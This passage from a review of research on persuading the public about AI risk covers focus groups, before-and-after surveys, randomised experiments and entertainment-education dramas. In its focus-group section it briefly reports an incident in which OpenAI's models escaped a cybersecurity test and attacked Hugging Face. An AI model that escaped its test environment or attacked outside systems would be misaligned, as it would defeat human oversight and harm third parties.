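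Respondents gave the teenager case and the power plant case almost the same support, but they did not have to choose between them. A power cut is much less serious than extinction, and supporting a fine takes no effort, but the power plant case does involve an AI system acting outside human control. People seem able to take that idea seriously when it comes with a specific event and a company to hold responsible.

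### A real incident in place of warnings

Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups that bear on whether implausibility is the problem. It held them in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The groups took dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no sponsor.

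In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Engagious found that the incident had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants had regarded the danger as conjecture in the first round but now saw it as something that had begun to happen.

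National media had covered the incident before either round began. ABC News had published *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) by 22 July. Yet most participants had not heard about the incident before their session, and many were horrified when they did. This shows how an event can dominate conversation among people who follow AI and not reach others. It also suggests that advocates may not need to invent a frightening story if they can tell a true one to people who missed it.

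The focus groups are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Engagious published no scores or group sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The claim that AI makes people dumber had done badly because users did not think it applied to them, and Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. The second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the script more convincing. Demand effects are also a problem, because participants could fairly easily guess the purpose of a script that moves from harms to regulation.

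The second-round participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script's own mention of Hollywood probably encouraged them. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such stories make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. In these groups, though, the stories seemed to give people a familiar way to understand a real event. *Terminator* may make an unsupported warning sound silly but help people grasp a warning that has other support.

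### Everyday harms or extinction first

Some advocates still want to tell the public directly about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an April gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to regular people about AI catastrophe. The speakers included Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. Politicians disagree about what worries voters. In June, Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* pointed to a profile of Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate who thought voters did care about existential risk. Representative Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, said in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* that voters' main concern was whether AI would devastate their own or their children's economic future.

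Google search data, as well as the message ranking, supports starting with everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and that year's international summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in August 2025, when the media reported the death of Adam Raine. The rise shows people connecting a particular harm with a demand for rules, though it isn't evidence of lasting support for regulation because searches tend to follow news coverage.

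Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and policy of an imagined local candidate and asked people whether the policy would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Proposing to make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. This is some evidence that messages about children win votes, though people don't predict their own votes very reliably. It doesn't show that messages about extinction would do worse, because no candidate in the experiment campaigned on extinction.

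Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic ones. Legislators angry about chatbots and suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single political cause.

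They also admit that the plan could get no further than parental controls or age limits. Casar's answer to fears about jobs was a plan to keep Americans at work if AI replaces large numbers of them, which does nothing to stop a company from losing control of a model. The children theme has a better chance of leading to safety tests, since testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide means examining the model before the public uses it. That chance should probably matter more to an advocate choosing between the two leading themes than the difference in their scores.

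Engagious combines the two approaches in its recommended script, which starts with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy, then moves to the Hugging Face incident, then to catastrophic risks, and ends with specific rules. Conservatives accepted these rules grudgingly, but preferred them to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

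However, first-round participants had supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that result holds more widely, advocates don't need to convince people about extinction to win support for these measures. They may still need to do so for more drastic ones, such as halting the development of superintelligence, which would make little sense to someone worried only about chatbots' effects on children.

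Engagious did not report trying its script in the opposite order. Researchers could test that order cheaply by giving half of a large sample the same paragraphs with extinction first. A month later, they could ask everyone which policies they supported and whether they had contacted anyone about them.

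## Experiments with articles, videos and talks about AI risk

Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction ranked last among the themes they tested, but a ranking cannot show whether a message changes anyone's mind. Other researchers have tested that more directly by giving people an article, a clip or a talk about AI risk and then asking how likely or serious they thought the danger was. Most recorded more concern afterwards. It is harder to say how much of the increase the material caused, and the answer depends mainly on which groups the researchers compared.

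### News items, before and after

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults for the Existential Risk Observatory, which published the results in 2023. Each of ten groups of 50 read one article or watched one video about existential risk from AI, and answered the same questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

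Videos changed answers by 4.8 points more than articles on average, and women's answers changed by 4.3 points more than men's. The first result is only weak evidence that video itself works better, because the videos and articles had different speakers, lengths and arguments. A CNN clip seems to have done especially well. One reader of the results attributed this to Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appeared in it. Data from fifty people who watched one clip is not enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

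The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven newer items, showing each to 50 Americans. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory thought trust in the outlet might explain the differences. More than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, Time or The Economist, compared with about 58% for Fox News, whose two items raised concern the least.

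Trust can't explain much of the pattern in the estimates, though. The largest rise (11 points) and one of the two smallest (about 4) both followed articles in Time, and the Fox News video raised estimates about as much as the item from The Economist. Prolific's users are unlike Fox's usual audience. A commenter on the study warned that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. An advocate can therefore learn very little from this about what would happen if Fox News warned its own viewers about AI, many of whom may not have heard the case before.

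The same round of surveys asked about policy. Before seeing any news items, 24% of participants supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Afterwards, 39% did. Support for a government ban if the companies did not pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%, as the Existential Risk Observatory reported in a companion post. These are big changes for a few minutes of news, but the highest support for a pause, 54%, came from the groups that saw items from CNN and CNBC, and both items were arguments for that pause. Some of those viewers may have changed their minds, while others may have repeated a recommendation they had just heard from a professor.

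### Answers that move by themselves

Georgiadis also reported that the news items had made 40% of participants more aware of AI as an extinction risk, ranging from 26% to 64% by item. A participant counted as more aware if they added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher up. Georgiadis treated the percentage estimates the same way, counting a higher number after the video as an effect and a lower number as no effect.

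This rule can indicate an effect where there is none. People asked twice for the chance of extinction often don't remember their first answer, or never had a firm one, so some will give a higher number the second time and others a lower one. For example, if 100 people watch a video that changes nobody's mind, 30 answers might still rise and 30 fall by similar amounts.

| | Higher answer | Lower answer | Same answer | Change in the average | Result under the rule |
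|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with no effect | 30 | 30 | 40 | None | 30% more aware |
| Video that moves 30 people | 30 | 0 | 70 | Up | 30% more aware |

A reader of the summary suggested using the change in the average instead, and the Observatory replied that the full paper did so in places. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is an average, so this flaw doesn't affect it. The flaw also has little effect on the result about lists. Only about 7% of participants had listed AI at the start, so few could have dropped it, and random drift is unlikely to make four people in ten add it. That result has a different problem, because participants had just watched or read something about AI causing extinction and it would be odd if AI had not come to mind.

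AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how much answers can drift in practice. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran four quick polls in 2024. In the largest, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or largely disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. Twenty percent gave a higher number, 15% a lower one and 65% the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If we counted only the increases, we would conclude that a fifth of them had become more aware.

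One of the eleven arguments was a dummy claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was among the worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. So people can rate an argument as compelling even if it has nothing to do with the risk. Participants' estimates also moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice.

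The dummy argument is a reason for caution about the pilot study in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, where 79% of people said that one of four short texts had made them more concerned. The form offered three ways to say "more concerned" (slightly, moderately or much) and only one way to say "less", so random answers would have made 60% appear more concerned. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3. Random answers would have averaged 1.0, and the actual average was 1.5. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had a reason to answer favourably.

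A story in which people gradually lose control to AI systems scored highest of the four texts (1.88), and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally scored lowest (1.24). With 25 readers per text, that difference could easily be chance. People also spent longest on the story, at just over four minutes. Wilson's pilot is a reasonable basis for the larger test of stories against explanations that Wilson hopes to run, but it can't support the claim that changing people's minds about AI is easy.

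### Fear, hope and a comparison group

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, avoided several of these problems by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it escaped control. One article focused only on the danger, another emphasised promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of them.

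| What Johanna measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Rose most with the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Rose with all three, with no clear difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause | Rose most with the fearful article |
| Intention to read more or start a conversation about AI risk | Rose slightly with the fearful and hopeful articles |

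The fearful article made people more likely to choose the top of the scale. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

Readers also found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one. Support for regulation was slightly higher among readers of the hopeful article, although the difference could be chance. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, and Johanna's analysis suggests that hope itself does not explain the hopeful article's slight lead. That article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by being more believable and by convincing people that regulation could work. This explanation is tentative because Johanna assigned the articles at random but not the feelings, and people who scare easily may favour regulation for other reasons.

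An advocate who wants a regulator can therefore probably use any of the three tones, as long as the audience ends up believing that a regulator would achieve something. Fear seems to matter more for winning support for a pause, which is a more drastic demand. Readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause, which makes sense because someone who has just read that the problem is being handled well has less reason to want one.

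Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, raised the main objection in the comments. There was only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have produced the differences. Johanna also acknowledged that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asked readers to be cautious. The finding that all three articles raised support for regulation is more reliable than any ranking of them, because it doesn't depend on what made the articles different.

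### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction, even when they persuade people, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the companies responsible. If they are right, a successful film about extinction could weaken support for rules that address those harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about extinction and other catastrophes, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in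 subject.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are sizable shifts for five headlines. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating.

The catastrophic headlines did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they seemed to lower ratings of how serious the harms would be, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The third, larger experiment found no such fall. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

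These results are good evidence against the version of the criticism in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. They are less relevant to the version in which extinction crowds other harms out of legislatures and newspapers. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, but legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so other harms could get less attention there even if the public worried about them as much as before. Still, advocates who disagree about whether to begin with jobs or with extinction have less reason to fear that one message will undermine the other.

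### Single victims and extra detail

Stories about present harms usually have an advantage over stories about extinction because they can be about a particular person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on how many people were affected.

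Concern rose after every story, and it rose more after stories with a single victim. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and vividness accounted for nearly all of the difference. (One chart's caption states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) The advice in the title follows from this result, but the difference was only 0.06 points on the concern scale, which would be tiny on any scale in common use. Ward's team could detect it because the sample was large.

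The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of drawing on news reports. This may be the more useful finding, because writers sometimes assume they can't portray individual victims of a danger that hasn't harmed anyone yet. The result suggests that they can invent a victim, as a novelist would.

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about sixteen possible problems with AI, including superintelligence, autonomous weapons and scams. A randomly chosen half saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem. The rest also read a longer description with examples, such as criminals who cloned a child's voice to ask the parents for money. The longer descriptions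 raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant.

Travis M. concludes that making risks more vivid did not reliably increase concern. That is fair, but a sample of 403 is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the estimate was in the expected direction. This result and Ward's are both consistent with a one-sentence warning having most of the effect, and detail and human interest adding a little more. Travis M. also points out that about three-quarters of the participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so their views may already have been fairly stable.

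### People who are new to the subject

If stable views explain the weak effects, people who have heard little about AI risk should change their views more. An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gave this some support. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed a survey before and after the event.

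The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
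| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. Of the 15 people who had heard a little, nine gave a higher answer, each by about 20 points, or roughly one range. The fall among experts came from two people, who also moved about one range each. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but they call the evidence weak, and two people are too few for the fall to need an explanation.

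One of the two researchers gave the talk whose persuasiveness they were measuring. They used anonymous polling and list many of the weaknesses themselves, including the pressure people may feel to agree after such a talk. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even those who had heard little came in with estimates about as high as everyone else's, which makes them unlike the Americans who seldom hear about AI and would never attend. The survey also asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, so someone impressed by the talk might decide in hindsight that they had known very little.

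Randomised experiments on other subjects support the same conclusion. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future. In one experiment, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

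The researchers reported effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above 54% of its members. Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Opinions about policy rose less evenly, by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

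Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on opinions about satellites, because the subject is less polarising. They also measured opinions more thoroughly in that experiment, which may account for some of the gap. But within the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their policy views by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly changed at all. The difference between these groups was less consistent for satellites. If the same is true of AI risk, studies of people who already follow AI news will understate how much a first encounter can change people's views. The experiments also show that a story can make a danger feel close without changing what people want done about it.

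### Counterarguments and experts

The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried on average. AI Impacts found the opposite in its first small poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. One likely reason the Harvard result differed from the first poll is that Soares could answer each objection, while people taking the poll read the objections last. A commenter on the poll suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, but nobody seems to have tried this.

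A film-maker deciding whether to include a sceptic faces the same choice. An unanswered sceptic may leave viewers less worried than before. But a film without a sceptic may seem like propaganda to the people it most needs to convince, and the polls did not measure trust.

Appeals to expert opinion have had mixed results. They were the least effective of the arguments in the AI Impacts poll. A commenter suggested that this was because the text gave, for example, an expert estimate of around 5% for the chance of extinction, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so the text would lead many of them to lower their estimates. In Wilson's pilot, a text about experts scored in the middle. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by the warnings of AI executives. Advocates often open with a list of worried scientists, and these results suggest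 they should at least check whether the estimate they quote is higher than the audience's own.

### Video against text

Georgiadis's larger effect for video came from comparing different items. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, made a cleaner comparison of the two formats with 7,609 Americans. They used 72 short clips, 48 of them political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described what was on screen, or see nothing.

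| Effect, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | Covid-19 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events really happened, video compared with text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that an event had taken place, but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. This held across age groups, parties and levels of political knowledge. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may overstate even video's small advantage in persuasion, because a transcript is dull to read and a well-written article would probably persuade better.

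How much each kind of effect matters depends on the type of AI film. Viewers of a documentary about a real incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test, need to believe that it happened, and footage or interviews should help convince them. This doesn't help a drama about a future takeover, because the audience knows that the events are invented.

The advertisements also slightly increased salience. People who watched one rated its subject as more important relative to other issues than people who saw nothing, by 0.15 standard deviations. Reading the transcript instead raised the rating by 0.11 standard deviations, which suggests that text can produce most of the effect of video.

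Newer production tools do not seem to change this. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on foreign policy that compared an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images and a short text. The video did no better than the plain long text, although the researchers had expected it to produce the strongest feelings and the largest changes in opinion. All three longer versions beat the short text on almost every measure, so a few extra paragraphs made more difference than video. Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, with some exceptions.

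All these experiments required people to look at what they were given. Outside an experiment, most people scroll past. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, told MIT News, in *Is watching believing?*, that video might catch more people's attention in a news feed and so reach a wider audience, even if it persuades each of them little better than text. If a video and an article persuade the same share of those who finish them, but ten times as many people finish the video, the video persuades ten times as many people. The best reason to make videos about AI risk is therefore that people who would never open an article might watch them. Experiments that require people to pay attention cannot test whether they would.

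### Minutes afterwards

Georgiadis, Johanna, Wilson, Ward's team, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares all surveyed people within minutes of the article, video or talk. At that point, people rate the danger from AI higher than they otherwise would. The randomised experiments suggest that the change is unlikely to be all drift, and in the larger ones it was a fraction of a step on a five-point scale. The increases of 7 points in estimates of extinction and 15 points in support for a pause come from before-and-after studies, and the lasting change in opinion is likely to be smaller.

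Part of what these studies measured may be attention rather than belief. Someone who has just read five headlines about catastrophe has it in mind, and will rate the risk higher than someone who has not. This heightened attention fades quickly, while a new belief might last, but a survey taken straight away cannot distinguish them. Georgiadis cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but did not test this for AI risk. The Observatory later named long-term effects as a subject for further work.

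The studies provide even less evidence about whether people act. Johanna's readers said they were slightly more likely to look for information or start a conversation over the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did. The Observatory's participants said they were more likely to vote in a hypothetical referendum on a pause.

The exposures were also very short, which is normal in this kind of research. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in 2025, includes a review of ten years of persuasion experiments in the journal PNAS, in which the median exposure was 101 seconds. Such experiments can reveal an immediate effect, but not the effect of watching related material for months. A six-hour drama series is more than 200 times as long as the median exposure, and viewers may come to care about its characters.

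## Drama series written to change behaviour

Health agencies and charities have much more experience with long dramas than AI safety advocates do. They have commissioned soap operas and television series about HIV, vaccination and violence between neighbours, and researchers have followed up months later to see what the audience did. Entertainment written to change a specific belief or behaviour is called entertainment-education.

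### Why a story might work where an argument fails

Narrative persuasion is a change in belief or attitude caused by following a story rather than weighing an argument. The best-known explanation is transportation, which Green and Appel (2024) describe in *Narrative Transportation* as a state of immersion. Someone absorbed in a plot has less attention left for objections.

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock set out this idea in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were more likely to agree with what the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. That is encouraging for anyone planning a drama about an invented AI disaster, but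 also a little worrying, because one murder is a poor reason to restrict psychiatric patients. However, Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed readers were and could not assign absorption at random, so readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping.

Michael Slater and Donna Rouner applied similar reasoning to entertainment-education in 2002. In their account, people argue back when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and they notice less when a drama holds their interest. The message therefore has to be part of the plot. If a scientist in an AI thriller stops to explain alignment for three minutes, viewers who disagree are likely to notice the persuasion and start arguing back.

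Characters matter as well as plot. Viewers may identify with a character, which *The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters* defines as a psychological merging of the self and the character. Writers often try to encourage this by making characters resemble the audience, though experiments on whether such resemblance helps have had mixed results. The psychologist Albert Bandura emphasised that characters also show people how to behave, since viewers see what someone likeable does and what follows from it. Many writers of these dramas use a scheme developed by the Mexican producer Miguel Sabido, in which one character does the right thing and prospers, another refuses and suffers, and a third wavers before changing. The audience is usually meant to follow the third character.

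### How big the effect is

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, published between 2009 and 2020. In 63 of these, the comparison group saw nothing or something unrelated. The average effect was 0.236 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 59% of it. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is like about one viewer in four moving up a point and the rest not changing.

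| What researchers measured | Average effect, in standard deviations | Where a person in the middle would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | Above 62% |
| Intentions | 0.30 | Above 62% |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | Above 61% |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | Above 58% |
| Importance given to the issue | 0.16 (could be zero) | Above 56% |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 (could be zero) | Above 52% |

The effect on behaviour is the most impressive of these, because people's attitudes often change without their behaviour changing. Its practical impact depends on how common the behaviour already is. If 20% of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations raises that to about 28%. If only 3% would, the same effect more than doubles the share, to between 6% and 7%.

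The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories, where people have little to do but watch, and 0.11 in field experiments, where plausible values ranged from slightly negative to 0.30. A producer should expect something closer to the field result, since audiences at home have more distractions.

The effects seemed to last. Studies that questioned people more than a day after the drama, and sometimes as long as two years after, found an average effect of 0.20, compared with 0.27 in studies that questioned them immediately. The small gap is weak evidence of how fast any one effect fades, because these were mostly different studies of different dramas. Almost all the studies that questioned people more than once afterwards found that the effect declined.

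None of this shows that stories persuade better than arguments. Only 14 of the comparisons set a story against a non-narrative message with the same information. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Other reviews disagree with one another. Xu (2022) combined 65 comparisons of stories with statistics and found almost no difference. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, reviewed only 14 studies but found that a single story kept an advantage over other messages in later measurements. The format may also matter. Shen, Sheer and Li found that health stories worked in audio and video but not reliably in print.

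The closest subject to AI risk in these reviews is the environment, where the danger is also large, partly in the future and hard to picture. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act, that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk, and that longer messages changed behaviour more than shorter ones. These findings are a better reason to try a series about AI than the general average, although people have seen floods and droughts but not an AI takeover.

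Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is that more people choose them. Participants in several studies enjoyed the story more than the plain version. But none of the studies that compared the two formats let people decide whether to watch, so the strongest practical argument for drama is still mostly untested.

### HIV tests in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young people's relationships, with messages about HIV and safe sex written into the plot. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019), the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested it with about 5,000 young adults in the cities of south-west Nigeria. They randomly assigned community screening centres to show either *Shuga* or another Nigerian television series without the health messages.

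The comparison was demanding because both groups had an outing, watched a drama and knew that researchers were interested in them. Any later difference between the groups had to come from the content of *Shuga*.

Eight months later, people who had watched *Shuga* were twice as likely to get tested for HIV as those who had not. They also knew more about the virus and had healthier attitudes to risky sex, and the women had fewer sexually transmitted infections. The infection result matters because it came from laboratory samples, whereas people can exaggerate in interviews to please a researcher. The doubling in testing is less dramatic than it sounds, because few people in either group took the test. A typical effect on behaviour would roughly double the rate of something so rare.

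Banerjee and colleagues also tried to find out why the drama worked. Some viewers saw extra material about what other young people thought, and some could watch with friends. If *Shuga* had worked mainly by making viewers want to fit in, these additions should have increased the effect, but they made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that information had probably mattered more than conformity. Viewers who felt more involved in the story changed more, as transportation theory predicts, but involvement was not randomly assigned, and the most involved viewers may have been readier to change from the start.

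### Teenage births in the United States

The most ambitious claim about a series' effect on a whole country concerns *16 and Pregnant*, a reality show rather than a scripted drama, which MTV launched in 2009. Each episode followed a teenager through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood, which looked exhausting. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% in its first 18 months, about a quarter of the total fall in that period.

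Kearney and Levine compared television markets, because nobody had randomised who could watch. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have worked, since a girl who is worried about pregnancy may be more likely to watch. They expected more people to see the new show where MTV was already popular, so they used MTV's ratings from before the launch to predict how many people in each market would watch it. The show could not have affected those earlier ratings. Economists call a predictor used in this way an instrumental variable.

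The comparison then works as follows, with invented numbers.

| Births per 1,000 teenage girls | Before the show | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets where MTV was popular | 40 | 34 | −15% |
| Markets where it was not | 40 | 36 | −10% |

Births fell by at least 10% in both places, so researchers attribute only the remaining five percentage points to the extra viewing. From many such comparisons, they can estimate how much births change with each additional ratings point, and then estimate the show's national effect. This method assumes that births would have fallen at the same rate in both kinds of market if MTV had never made the show. Nobody can check this parallel trends assumption directly, because the show did air.

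The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued that the assumption was wrong. In the two years before the launch, births to black teenagers had fallen more slowly in places where MTV was popular than elsewhere, and births to Hispanic teenagers had fallen faster. The show began during a severe recession, which could have affected these groups differently. When they allowed for that, the estimated effect shrank. They also found it odd that the clearest effect was among white teenagers, who were less likely to watch.

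In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner* (2018), Kearney and Levine replied that trends among white teenagers had been parallel and that the effect held for them. They argued that even if white teenagers watched less on average, the effect depends on how many of the teenagers whose decisions could change were watching. The estimate for Hispanic teenagers was larger but less precise. They also accused their critics of overfitting, which means adding so many adjustments that little variation remains for the show to explain. This is a reasonable complaint about one test, which gave every market its own trend over only six years of data.

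Their defence is weaker on placebo tests. In a placebo test, researchers pretend that the show began on an earlier date and check that they find no effect. Kearney and Levine pretended that it began in early 2008. They had estimated an effect of −3.6 for the real launch, and they got −1.3 for the pretend one, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error on the pretend estimate ran from about −4.7 to +2.1, so the test could not rule out a false effect as large as the one they attributed to the show.

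They also reprinted 18 placebo tests, from an earlier version of the critique, that let births in each market follow their own curve. They correctly stressed that significant false reductions appeared only in tests using data from as far back as 1999. But for three of the 18 pretend launches, the estimated change was bigger than for the real one (two reductions and one increase). These three results make the real estimate look less remarkable, although they are not independent because the tests overlap.

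The dispute prompted Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020) to write *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*. They argued that parallel trends before an event neither guarantee parallel trends after it nor are strictly necessary for them, which limits what either side can conclude. They also warned that failing to detect a difference in trends does not prove the trends were the same.

The two sides also disagreed about the internet evidence. Kearney and Levine had linked the show to more searches and tweets about birth control and abortion, and quoted viewers who said it made them want contraception. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2019), in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found no such positive link once they included the weeks without new episodes. Some viewers clearly reacted as Kearney and Levine described, but tweets cannot show how many births the show prevented.

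The show may well have reduced teenage births somewhat, but the 4.3% figure is much less secure than the results from Nigeria. It should probably not be the main evidence that a popular series can change a country's behaviour.

### Speaking up in Rwanda

In 1994, a radio station in Rwanda helped incite a genocide that killed three-quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the charity LaBenevolencija launched a radio soap opera meant to discourage such violence. *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*, follows two villages that fall into violence over land and government favours. It never mentions ethnicity, because censors would have objected. A boy and a girl from opposing villages fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

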